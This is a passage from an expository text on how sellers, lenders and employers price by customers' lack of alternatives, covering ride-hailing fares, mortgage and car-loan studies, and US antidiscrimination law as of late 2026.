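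A low phone battery is a plausible sign of a poor outside option, because the rider has little time to compare prices or wait for a cheaper ride. Chen's remark suggests that Uber could profit from using battery level, but nobody has shown that Uber uses it.

The tests people cite on whether Uber charges more when a phone's battery is low are very small. In 2023 the Belgian newspaper Dernière Heure priced one trip across Brussels on two phones. According to The Brussels Times' *Uber fares allegedly linked to phone battery levels*, the phone with 12 percent battery showed €17.56 and the one with 84 percent showed €16.60, a difference of about 6 percent. With only two phones, anything else that differed between them could explain the gap. The Daily Dot reported that commenters on a similar TikTok video said requesting rides on several phones from one spot could itself raise the price. Kumar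 (2025), in *Delhi man's experiment reveals issues with Uber's pricing*, describes a test that compared iPhones with Android phones as well as different battery levels, which makes the battery's effect harder to isolate.

Fares also differ a lot between phones for other reasons. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), 174 volunteers priced Uber and Lyft trips at nearly the same times. The median gap between the highest and lowest groups of prices on a route was 42 percent, after Consumer Reports corrected errors Uber had found. The study did not test battery levels, but if gaps that large are common, a 6 percent difference between two phones is not unusual.

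Uber said in June 2026 that it does not use battery level, phone model or other device information to set prices. *Uber riders complain they were charged more for paying with Amex cards* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a similar denial that also covers riders' payment cards and account balances. A low battery could still affect a fare through the timing and GPS differences described earlier, for instance if power-saving mode slows the app. Swapping the battery levels between phones over many trials would help isolate the battery's effect.

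Ride-hailing apps' discounts deserve more suspicion than their alleged use of phone battery levels to set fares. Consumer Reports had 37 volunteers check the same Lyft trip in Atlanta within one minute. Nearly all of them saw a fare of about $13 or $15 before discounts, but fares after discounts ranged from $2.28 to $14.99. Uber and Lyft deny personalizing base fares but acknowledge using personal data for promotions, such as offers to win back customers who have stopped riding. Riders who depend on the app too much to stop using it don't get those offers.

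Gretchen Forsyth, a legally blind 75-year-old who lives near Las Vegas, relies on the two apps for groceries and medical appointments and told Consumer Reports that she feels "trapped". The investigation did not find that either company charged her more than other riders. But someone who has to keep riding will not qualify for an offer aimed at people who have stopped.

Many other riders have an alternative but don't use it. Fossett, Luca and Xu (2025), in *Leaving Money on the Dashboard*, found that only 16 percent of people who opened one of the two apps also opened the other. They estimate that because comparing prices takes a little effort, the companies get over $300 million more in bookings each year in New York City alone. Uber's terms for outside developers limit services that would compare prices automatically.

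In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, Lyft and Instacart, to explain how they set prices and, where relevant, workers' pay. The orders are part of a study and do not accuse the companies of breaking the law (James 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond.

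### Stores in poor neighborhoods

Ride fares also vary between neighborhoods. Consumer Reports cites research showing that Uber charged more for trips to and from expensive hotels, which looks like pricing by willingness to pay. Another study found higher Uber and Lyft fares in Chicago for trips linked to poorer and less white areas. Those riders may have had fewer alternatives, but drivers may also have had to travel further to reach them, which would raise the cost of the trip. Lyft called the Chicago study deeply flawed.

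Researchers faced the same difficulty long before pricing software existed. In *The Poor Pay More* (1963), the sociologist David Caplovitz reported interviews with 464 families living in public housing in New York. Many had bought furniture, televisions and appliances on credit from local merchants and door-to-door sellers, often at high prices. Department stores a subway ride away were cheaper, but many families could not use them because they could not get credit there.

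In a 1968 report, the Federal Trade Commission compared stores in Washington, D.C. Goods that cost $100 wholesale sold for an average of $255 in stores serving mainly low-income customers and $159 in other stores. If the wholesale price were the only cost of making a sale, the price rule would imply elasticities of about 1.6 and 2.7.

But the low-income stores had much higher costs. They sold 93 percent of their goods on installment credit, compared with 27 percent at the other stores, and they lost more to unpaid debts and spent more on staff. Their profit was only slightly higher as a share of sales, and considerably lower as a return on the owners' investment. On these figures, most of the extra markup went to cover higher costs.

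The customers' lack of alternatives still mattered. A store with high costs normally loses customers to a cheaper one, but these stores could survive because their customers could not get credit elsewhere. High markups may also have attracted more small stores, each with its own rent and staff to pay, until little profit was left. Poor alternatives can therefore raise prices without making any seller rich. Because the stores sold nearly everything on credit, part of the price of a television was in effect a charge for the risk that the buyer would not finish paying for it.

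## Loans

Like the Washington stores that sold televisions on installment, lenders can charge a single price that reflects both a borrower's risk and their lack of alternatives. The two are especially hard to separate in credit because they often have the same cause. A missed payment, for example, suggests a borrower is risky and also makes other lenders turn them away. If that borrower pays a high rate, the lender may be covering its losses, using its market power, or both.

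An interest rate has three parts:

**rate = funding cost + expected loss + margin**

The funding cost is what the lender pays to obtain the money and run the loan. The expected loss is the chance of default multiplied by the share of the loan the lender would then lose. The margin is what remains. Risk-based pricing changes the expected loss, while a borrower's outside option affects the margin.

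Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, has a funding cost of 5 percent and loses half the loan whenever a borrower defaults. (To keep the sums simple, ignore unpaid interest.) Two borrowers each have a 10 percent chance of default, so the lender breaks even on both at 10 percent. One of them has compared lenders and holds an offer of 11 percent. The other has asked nobody else and would pay up to 18 percent before giving up on the loan. A third borrower also compares lenders but has a 24 percent chance of default. If the lender knows all this, it does best to charge:

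| Borrower | Funding cost | Expected loss | Margin | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares lenders | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11% |
| Equally risky, doesn't compare | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18% |
| Riskier, compares lenders | 5 | 12 | 1 | 18% |

On a loan of $10,000, the second borrower pays $700 more than the first for the same risk. But an outsider who saw only the rates would group the second borrower with the third. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how risky each borrower is, or find loans on which someone other than the lender bears the risk.

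### Mortgages that somebody else guarantees

Most US mortgages fit the second description. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy ordinary mortgages from lenders and take on the risk of default, for fees based on factors such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures loans, mostly to people with lower credit scores and small down payments. If two borrowers are in the same fee category, a difference between their rates should not reflect credit risk.

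*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers rated equally risky, particularly in neighborhoods with many minority residents. The researchers estimated the total cost at over $450 million a year.

Bartlett and colleagues also compared traditional lenders with fintech lenders, which handle applications online and rely heavily on software. In a widely quoted 2019 draft, they estimated the gap at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on home purchase loans and found that fintech lenders discriminated about 40 percent less than lenders who met borrowers face to face. In the published version, they found similar gaps at both kinds of lender on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Fintech lenders had smaller gaps only on FHA loans from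 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Setting rates by software instead of leaving them to a loan officer removes one source of unequal treatment, but the lender still earns more from people who don't shop around.

The main objection is that the interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. US borrowers can lower their rate by buying discount points upfront, each costing 1 percent of the loan. A point lowers the rate by about 22 basis points on average, so on a $200,000 mortgage, one borrower might pay a rate of 6.5 percent and another $2,000 upfront for a rate of 6.28 percent. A researcher who saw only the rates would think the lender had favored the second borrower. A difference of about a third of a point in what borrowers bought would be enough to produce the gap in the 2019 draft.

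*Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2020) used data on rates, points and fees together, and also found higher rates for minority borrowers, but differences in points offset them. Lenders offered everyone the same trade-off between points and rates, and minority borrowers tended to choose fewer points and a higher rate, perhaps because they had less cash to spare. Total fees did not differ by race or ethnicity. The study used FHA loans, so it does not show whether points also explain the gaps on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

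A lender still bears some risk on a guaranteed loan, because it may have to buy the loan back if it made mistakes in the paperwork. Some large lenders paid the government close to $5 billion in total over faulty FHA loans. A lender worried about this might charge more to borrowers it expected to default, even though the loans were insured.

### Borrowers who ask only one lender

Two ethnic groups can pay the same on average while many people in both pay too much. In *Paying Too Much?*, Bhutta, Fuster and Hizmo (2024) studied overpayment using records from Optimal Blue, a platform that over 600 US mortgage lenders use to set and lock in rates. For 67,537 home loans in 20 metropolitan areas, they compared the rate a borrower accepted with what other lenders could have offered on the same day for nearly the same loan, after adjusting for points.

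Their main measure is how much a borrower could expect to save by asking one more lender, chosen at random:

**expected saving = sum of the savings at every cheaper lender / number of other lenders**

Suppose five lenders would offer 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 6.4 and 6.6 percent, and a borrower has accepted 6.4. Of the other four lenders, three would save the borrower 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 points, and the borrower would ignore the fourth's higher offer. The expected saving from one more quote, from a lender picked at random among the four, is 0.9/4 points, or about 22 basis points.

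Borrowers in the data overpaid by an average of 18 basis points. FHA borrowers overpaid by an average of 28, and a quarter of them by over 40. On a $200,000 loan, 28 basis points come to about $560 in the first year. People with "jumbo" loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and mostly go to high earners, could expect to save only 4 basis points. Overpayment was also greatest in areas with low incomes, fewer graduates and more minority residents, though borrowers there may have taken out different kinds of loan.

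In a much larger sample, Bhutta and colleagues compared borrowers who seemed identical and took the same loan on the same day in the same area. The borrower at the 90th percentile paid a rate 55 basis points higher than the one at the 10th, equivalent to about $6,250 upfront on a $250,000 mortgage. For FHA loans the gap was 72 basis points, although lenders bear little of the risk. Differences between lenders, branches and loan officers explained some of the variation, but a gap of 26 basis points remained in the most detailed comparison.

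Negotiation probably explains much of the remainder. Lenders can grant an "exception", a better rate than the standard one, to match a competitor's offer. They keep formal procedures for exceptions because uneven discounts can break fair-lending law. A borrower without a competing offer, like the second borrower in the earlier example, has nothing for a lender to match.

In a national survey, half of new mortgage borrowers had seriously considered only one lender, and 3 percent had considered more than three. Yet 95 percent were satisfied that they had received the lowest rate they could qualify for. Borrowers often had good alternatives they didn't know about, like the German employees who thought other firms paid no better. Expensive lenders earned higher profits per dollar lent, and their customers did not report better service.

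Having more lenders in an area mainly helped borrowers who already knew how to shop for a loan. The gap in rates between the most and least sophisticated borrowers was wider in less concentrated local markets, so the number of lenders would be a poor measure of how well competition protects less sophisticated borrowers.

Some borrowers may have good reason not to shop around. As Bhutta and colleagues recount, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) argue that risky borrowers accept poor offers because they fear rejection elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues found that borrowers with many credit inquiries tended to pay more than those with a moderate number, possibly because some had kept applying after being turned down. Bhutta and colleagues reply that well-qualified borrowers overpay too, and that the FHA, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac largely set approval standards, so a borrower whom one lender accepts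 should usually be able to find another. But a borrower who wrongly expects to be rejected will still take the first offer, and is closer to a captive customer than to a rich buyer who doesn't bother to compare prices.

### Car loans, by haggling and by formula

Mortgage data show what borrowers paid, but not what a profit-maximizing system would have charged them. In *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin estimated this for US car loans, using over 2.1 million loan approvals, starting in 2009, from a lender that worked only through car dealers. The lender quoted the dealer a rate based on the buyer's risk. The dealer's finance manager then negotiated a rate with the buyer, and the dealer usually kept the difference.

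This lender already used statistical models to predict which approved buyers would take a loan. Price optimization adds a search for the rate that maximizes

expected profit = chance of taking the loan × (chance of repayment × interest earned above funding cost − chance of default × loss)

where the loss was half of the funding cost over the life of the loan, counting the money lent and the interest on it. Both risk and alternatives therefore affect the rate.

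The lender's records were misleading, as in the earlier example of managers who adjusted pay to suit each worker. Dealers had raised rates for people who seemed likely to accept them, which made buyers look less sensitive to rates than they were. The researchers corrected for this using the average rate on similar loans in other regions in the same month, which local haggling could not have affected. Without the correction, the formula would have recommended an average rate of around 30 percent.

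The lender sorted buyers into five tiers by risk. The elasticities in the table count a rise in the interest rate from 10 to 10.1 percent as a 1 percent increase:

| Risk tier | Elasticity | Dealers' average change to the lender's rate, in percentage points | Extra profit from optimized rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 1.10 | +0.69 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.96 | −0.03 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 17% |
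| 4 | 0.80 | −0.57 | 28% |
| 5 (riskiest) | 0.54 | −0.91 | 45% |

The riskiest buyers were only half as responsive to the interest rate as the safest. This may be because they had fewer lenders to choose from, or because buyers who think they may well default have less reason to care about the rate.

Dealers raised the lender's profits by about 11 percent, mostly by charging the safest buyers more. They reduced rates for the riskiest buyers, perhaps because a default would cost the lender and not the dealer. Optimized rates would have raised profits by a further 20 percent, with the largest gain from the buyers least likely to walk away. Letting dealers haggle on top of the optimized rates would have added less than 1 percent. Phillips told Columbia Business School that negotiation adds much less once a firm uses data to set its prices well.

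The average rate would have risen from 6.75 to 7.72 percent. It would not have risen further mainly because the lender's rules prevented the formula from setting a rate more than 2 percentage points above the lender's quoted rate. The most profitable rate was usually above that limit, as expected where the elasticity is below 1.

Nobody in the study paid these rates, so the study is evidence of what lenders could do. Phillips also worked for Nomis Solutions, which sells pricing software to lenders. The estimated gain for the riskiest tier may be too high, because the formula assumes that raising someone's rate doesn't make them more likely to default.

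The same method led to the opposite recommendation for a second lender, which made car loans online at rates it set centrally. Only 20 percent of its approved applicants took a loan, compared with 69 percent at the first lender. Phillips and colleagues estimated that it should cut its average rate from 6.2 to 4.9 percent, which would raise its profit by 38 percent. People who apply for a car loan online can easily look at another site. An optimizer doesn't always raise prices, although even at this lender the safest applicants were about twice as responsive to rates as the riskiest.

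Dealers sometimes charge risky buyers high markups. Jiang, Wei and colleagues studied several banks that stopped dealers from marking up rates and paid them a fixed percentage of each loan instead. Rates fell for buyers with low credit scores and rose for those with high scores. The banks nonetheless lost customers with low scores, despite offering them lower rates, and gained customers with high scores. Dealers seem to have steered buyers toward whichever bank paid the dealer best, so a cheaper loan improves a buyer's options only if the dealer mentions it.

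Low, Lanning and colleagues (2020) found in *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation* that many car buyers respond much less to finance charges than to charges for the vehicle. A dealer can exploit this by taking $500 off the price of the car and adding $500 in interest.

### Rates set at random

Experiments avoid the problem of dealers who adjust rates to suit the buyer. Many US credit card companies routinely test offers at random but rarely publish the results. For *Credit Elasticities in Less-Developed Economies*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) persuaded a large South African lender to run such a test openly. Its customers were almost all working poor, and it usually charged them 7.75 to 11.75 percent a month, depending on risk. South Africa had no cap on such rates at the time. In 2003 the lender wrote to more than 58,000 former clients with good repayment records and offered each a randomly chosen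 rate, usually below their normal one.

Lower rates attracted few extra borrowers. Karlan and Zinman estimated an elasticity of 0.28 for rates at or below the usual ones. Cutting the rate from the highest in this range, 11.75 percent, to the lowest, 3.25 percent, would have raised the share who applied by only 2.6 percentage points, from an average of about 8.5 percent.

The elasticity jumped to 3.3 for offers above the usual rates. This figure is less certain because only 632 people received such offers, but it changes the advice to the lender. A pricing system that had tested only discounts would estimate that the rate had little effect on these borrowers' demand and recommend charging them more, which would have driven many of them away.

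It isn't clear where borrowers who turned down the higher rates went. Credit records showed no large increase in borrowing from other formal lenders. These borrowers may have borrowed from friends, family or moneylenders, or they may have refused because paying more than last time felt unfair. If they refused because it felt unfair, their resentment gave them some protection that their alternatives did not. New customers have less of this protection because they have no earlier rate to compare with.

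People who paid higher rates also fell further behind on their loans. This makes it harder to separate a rate into risk and margin, because a larger margin can itself increase the expected loss. A lender that overcharges a group of borrowers may later see more of them default and raise their rates again, apparently to cover the risk.

The experiment also tested whether the lender could gain by charging less. For each percentage point it took off the monthly rate, it lost about 2.60 rand in revenue per letter sent and recovered 0.90 rand through better repayment, a net loss of 1.70 rand, or about 25 US cents at the time. Since raising rates was also unprofitable, its usual rates were close to the most profitable ones.

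Women and people on lower incomes were slightly more responsive to the interest rate than the average client, with elasticities of 0.33 and 0.32, contrary to the common assumption that poor borrowers will pay anything. But they seemed to care more about how long they had to repay. The lender suggested a random loan length to 493 borrowers, and each extra month led them to borrow about 16 percent more. This effect was clear only for those with lower incomes, and it is tentative because the sample was small.

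Borrowers who are short of cash have good reason to look at the monthly payment first. This lender charged interest on the original amount throughout, so a 1,000 rand loan at 7.75 percent a month cost 328 rand a month over four months, or 161 over twelve. The twelve-month loan has about half the monthly payment but three times the total interest, 930 rand instead of 310. A lender that optimizes the length of a loan as well as the rate could therefore earn more from people with little cash without raising the rate.

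### Better predictions of default

Lenders also use machine learning to predict who will repay. Suppose an older model gives two borrowers the same 10 percent chance of default, and a newer one correctly gives them 4 and 16 percent. In the earlier example, both would have paid 11 percent with a margin of 1 percentage point. If the margin stays the same, they now pay 8 and 14 percent. Each rate still follows the lender's costs, but the riskier borrower is worse off.

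In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on US mortgages with a traditional model and with machine learning, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a switch to machine learning. In their simulated credit market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between ethnic groups and within them. This was mainly because it could fit more complicated relationships between default and the usual financial data, and less because it could infer a borrower's ethnicity from other features. Removing proxies for ethnicity would therefore leave most of the effect in place.

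Better predictions can also raise the margin if only one lender has them. In the example, that lender knows the safer borrower costs it only 7 percent, while its rivals still offer 11 percent. It can win the borrower with a rate just below 11 percent and keep a margin of nearly 4 percentage points.

If the better-informed lender keeps taking the safer borrowers, its rivals are left with the riskier ones, on whom they lose money at 11 percent. Once the rivals raise their rate to 14 percent, the safer borrowers have a worse outside option, and the informed lender can charge them nearly 14 percent as well. The safer borrowers end up paying more because a lender has discovered that they are safe. Competition pushes their rate back down toward 8 percent only when a second lender can make the same prediction.

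### When nobody else will lend

A lender with better predictions can clearly help people whom every other lender refuses. Traditional lenders often reject applicants with no credit history because they can't tell which ones are safe and which are risky. An automated lender that uses other data, such as records of regular rent payments, may find that some of them would repay. It may also be able to make loans too small to justify an hour of a loan officer's time.

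Borrowers with poor outside options can gain from a new lender and still pay a large margin. If lending to one of them costs 7 percent and the borrower would pay up to 18 percent, a lender with no rivals can charge 18. The claim that borrowers are no worse off holds because it compares this loan with no loan, but the lender takes the 11-point margin. How much of the gain the borrower keeps depends on whether another lender arrives.

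The South African lender illustrates both sides of this. Its clients generally lacked the credit history or collateral to borrow from banks, which charged 3 to 4 percent a month. Other finance companies charged 20 to 30 percent a month for one-month loans. The lender charged 7.75 to 11.75 percent a month and gave borrowers more time to repay. It was also one of the most profitable small-loan companies in the country, had few close competitors and turned away about half of new applicants. It relied on both credit scores and loan officers' judgment, but an automated lender in the same position would face the same incentives.

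Newer evidence on access comes from buy now, pay later loans, which let shoppers pay for a purchase in a few installments, usually without interest. *Buy Now, Pay Later* (2026), a review of the research, finds that these loans help some people through short-term cash problems but worsen the difficulties of others whose finances are already strained. Chan and colleagues (2025) linked UK regulatory data on these loans to credit files and found no strong evidence that they increased people's overall debts or missed payments. Shupe and Palloni (2025) likewise found little effect on whether people repaid their other debts. Papich (2022) found that access led people to borrow more, but also that they had smaller overdue balances.

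*Buy Now, Pay Later* (Guttman-Kenney et al., 2023) reports that some UK shoppers paid the installments on interest-free loans with a credit card, which can turn a free loan into one at a high rate. People with cash in the bank don't need to do this, so the same advertised terms can cost more for those with fewer ways to pay. This happens without any personalized rate, and the interest goes to the card company instead of the original lender.

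## What antidiscrimination law reaches

US antidiscrimination laws forbid firms to treat people worse because of traits such as race, sex, religion or age, but having few alternatives is not a protected trait. A lender that charges someone more because every other lender has turned them down breaks none of these laws, unless the higher price also correlates with a protected trait.

Suppose half of the 200 workers in the earlier wage example are Black and half are white, and that group B, whose members have poor outside options, contains 60 of the Black workers and 40 of the white ones. A firm that offers group A 20 and group B 16 then offers Black workers 17.60 on average and white workers 18.40. The Black workers may have a legal claim over that 80-cent gap. The gap of 4 between groups A and B is not unlawful in itself, and the 40 white workers in group B have no claim. If group B had contained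 50 workers of each race, the average offer would have been the same for both races, and the firm could still have offered group B a fifth less for the same work.

### Car dealers and reservation prices

The best-known evidence that sellers use race and sex to judge what people will pay comes from the law professor Ian Ayres, who sent testers to bargain for new cars at dealerships around Chicago. The testers were similar in age and education, followed the same script, and told dealers they didn't need financing, so credit risk could not explain a higher price. Ayres reported in 1991 that dealers' final offers would have earned them an average profit of $362 from white men, $504 from white women, $783 from Black men and $1,237 from Black women.

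Ayres and the economist Peter Siegelman published a larger study in 1995, with more than 300 paired visits. White men again got the lowest prices, but this time Black men fared worst. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. The gap was $410 for Black women and $92 for white women.

In the first study, testers tended to get worse deals from salespeople of their own race and sex, which a dislike of some customers doesn't easily explain. Ayres and Siegelman thought dealers might instead be using race and sex to guess customers' reservation prices, though they cautioned that their data did not strongly support any single theory.

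A dealer could expect Black buyers to pay more, even though they had lower incomes on average, because the most profitable price depends on how a group's reservation prices are spread out as well as on their average. Suppose a car costs the dealer $10,000, and every buyer in one group would pay up to $10,500. In another group of 100, 80 people would pay up to $10,200, and the other 20 would pay up to $11,500 because they think the sticker price is fixed. The second group would pay slightly less on average, $10,460, but the dealer earns more by charging it $11,500 and selling to 20 people ($30,000) than by charging $10,200 and selling to all 100 ($20,000). A survey from the time suggested that Black consumers were about twice as likely as white consumers to believe that sticker prices were not negotiable.

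Charging Black buyers more for a car is illegal even if the dealer's only motive is profit, because Section 1981, a law from 1866, gives people of all races the same right to make contracts. No general federal law forbids dealers from charging women more.

### The market as a defense

Employers have often argued that they paid women less because women would accept less, and that this was how the market worked. Courts have ruled differently depending largely on whether the women and men did the same job.

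At Corning Glass Works, women inspected glassware by day. State laws barred women from working at night, so when the company added a night shift it hired men, and it paid them more because they refused to do the job for women's pay. In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the Supreme Court accepted that taking advantage of this situation "may be understandable as a matter of economics". It still found that the company had broken the Equal Pay Act of 1963, which requires equal pay for women and men who do equal work in the same establishment.

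In *AFSCME v. Washington* (1985), a union sued Washington State over pay after a study for the state found that jobs held mainly by women paid about 20 percent less than jobs rated equally demanding that were held mainly by men. The state based its pay on surveys of what other employers paid. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the state, writing that "neither law nor logic deems the free market system a suspect enterprise."

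Using software to set a separate wage for each person in the same job is closer to Corning's conduct than to Washington's. The state paid a going rate for each job and did not estimate how little any worker would accept.

*Rizo v. Yovino* concerned Fresno County, California, which set new employees' salaries at 5 percent above their previous pay. Aileen Rizo, a math consultant, discovered that male colleagues earned more for the same work. Her previous salary was a good guide to her outside option, so the county's formula carried differences in outside options into pay. The Equal Pay Act allows pay differences based on a "factor other than sex", but the Ninth Circuit held in 2020 that such a factor must relate to the job and that prior pay does not. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, has accepted prior pay as such a factor.

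A score that predicts who will accept low pay would probably fail the Ninth Circuit's test too. The Equal Pay Act would then reach further than the example of Black and white workers suggests, because an employee can compare their pay directly with that of someone of the other sex. A woman in group B could point to a man in group A who earns 4 more, even if women and men earned the same on average, and a man in group B could in principle point to a woman in group A. But the law covers only employees, so it doesn't help drivers and couriers whom platforms treat as independent contractors.

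Accurate statistics do not make it legal to use a protected trait. Los Angeles once took almost 15 percent more from women's pay than from men's for the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court found this illegal in 1978, even though the statistics were correct, because many women do not live longer than the average man. An employer that offers women less because its data show that women tend to accept less has the same legal problem.

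### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A pricing system that takes race as an input and charges Black customers more would be an example, and so would one whose designers chose a proxy for race in order to do the same. Disparate impact requires no intent and covers neutral rules that harm a protected group without sufficient justification.

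The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case that JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) summarizes. The company required a high school diploma and certain test scores for jobs that people without them could do well, which excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main law against employment discrimination, in 1991. A claim has three steps:

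1. The worker shows that a specific practice causes a significant disparity between protected groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and serves a business necessity.
3. If it does, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Which of the two doctrines applies depends on the transaction:

| Transaction | Main federal law | Protected traits | Does it cover disparate impact? |
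|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | Title VII | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Yes, by statute |
| Rents and mortgages | Fair Housing Act | The same, plus disability and having children | Yes, by a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
| Loans of all kinds | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance | Disputed |
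| Contractors' pay, cars, groceries, ride fares | Section 1981 | Race | No |

Receiving public assistance is the only trait in the table that is close to poverty. A separate law protects workers aged 40 and over. It is unclear how far disparate impact applies to pay differences between women and men, because Title VII borrows the Equal Pay Act's exception for factors other than sex.

The last row's limit to intentional race discrimination matters a lot for software that learns. If a grocery app finds that people with certain phones and shopping hours rarely leave, and it charges them more, nobody has chosen to charge Black customers more, even if most of those people are Black. The firm may not be liable even if it knows about the result. In a 1979 case about a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men, the Supreme Court defined intent as acting "because of" the harm to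 a group, not merely "in spite of" it. The Ninth Circuit relied on this definition in *AFSCME*. A firm that sees the pattern in its sales reports and leaves the software running could therefore be an exploiter on Ferguson's account, which requires only negligence, without committing disparate treatment.

### Is extra profit a business necessity?

Where disparate impact does apply, the case may depend on the second step. Suppose a lender charges more to borrowers who don't shop around, and these borrowers are disproportionately Latino. The lender can show that the practice makes money, so the question is whether profit is a sufficient justification.

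Some official statements suggest that profit might be a legitimate objective. A 1994 policy statement by federal lending regulators listed "cost and profitability" among the factors that could be relevant. A 2020 rule from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) named profit as a possible legitimate objective, but a court blocked the rule before it took effect.

However, an optimizer adopts a practice only because it predicts that the practice will raise profit. If profit alone justified a practice, nearly everything an accurate optimizer did would be justified, and disparate-impact law would almost never apply to one. The third step would not help, because a less discriminatory alternative would usually earn less. In the wage example, the firm earns 720 with a single wage and 800 with separate wages. But if the lender's legitimate aim is only to cover its costs, it can do that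 without charging more to people who don't compare offers.

Title VII's wording also favors the narrower reading, since a worker's lack of other offers has nothing to do with how well they do the job. For loans, Bartlett and colleagues argue that courts have treated assessing creditworthiness as the legitimate business need. On that view, the mortgage rate gaps they measured were unlawful even if they came entirely from borrowers' shopping habits.

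Bartlett and colleagues turned this argument into a procedure for checking algorithms, the input accountability test:

1. Name a legitimate target, such as a borrower's risk of default.
2. For each input the algorithm uses, estimate **input = a + b × target + remainder**.
3. Check whether the remainder is related to a protected trait. If it is, the algorithm may not use that input.

They illustrate the test with an employer that needs strong workers and uses height as a proxy for strength. Taller people tend to be stronger, so height helps predict strength. But women are shorter on average than men of the same strength. The part of height that strength doesn't explain is therefore related to sex, so height fails the test. The employer would have to measure strength itself. The Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1977, when it rejected Alabama's minimum height and weight requirements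 for prison guards.

A score for how likely a borrower is to accept a high rate would fail the test if Latino borrowers scored higher than other borrowers who were equally risky. But this result depends on the first step, choosing the legitimate target. If the target were "what this borrower will pay", the score would estimate the target itself and might pass however much it harmed Latino borrowers. Using the test enforces a decision that profit from captive customers is not a legitimate aim, but the test can't justify that decision.

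Such checks also face technical objections. With enough data, almost any input will have a remainder slightly related to race, so regulators would need to decide how strong a relationship to allow. Checking inputs one at a time can also miss proxies that arise only when inputs are combined. The law professor Talia Gillis calls reliance on such checks the "input fallacy" and argues that regulators should test the prices an algorithm produces.

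### Federal rules in late 2026

The US government has largely stopped using disparate impact. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. An executive order can't repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court decision, so the order's effects vary between areas of law.

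The law has changed most for credit. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to an "effects test", meaning disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule, effective July 21, stating that the Act recognizes no such test. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* quotes the bureau's argument that the "statutory language does not authorize disparate-impact liability." Disparate treatment remains illegal. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already dropped disparate impact from its inspections and enforcement.

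The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. The parties will file arguments until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, and thinks the justices may well side with the bureau because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second lawsuit on October 29.

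Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Federal law gives people with car loans, credit cards or student loans no such alternative, so they have the most to lose if the courts uphold the bureau's rule.

In January 2026, HUD proposed to repeal its disparate-impact regulations and leave the standards to the courts. The proposal was still not final when Lehman (2026) wrote about it in late April in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. Repeal would not end disparate-impact claims in housing, because the Supreme Court accepted them in its 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision, as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* points out.

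Disparate-impact liability is most secure in employment law, because Congress wrote it into Title VII. But on June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its interpretation of the disparate-impact provisions was unconstitutional. According to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026), the opinion makes business necessity easy to show and requires plaintiffs to identify an equally effective alternative. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. An employer could easily argue that saving money on wages meets that standard.

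The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains, and workers can still sue under Title VII or state law. In October the EEOC sent the White House a plan to withdraw its decades-old guidelines, but those mainly concern hiring tests and would have done little about personalized pay.

Losing federal enforcement may matter more for personalized terms than for other practices, such as an employer's diploma requirement, which job applicants know about. A borrower sees only their own rate, and usually can't tell that it belongs to a pattern until someone with legal powers obtains the lender's records.

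### What states do instead

State officials have some of those powers. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

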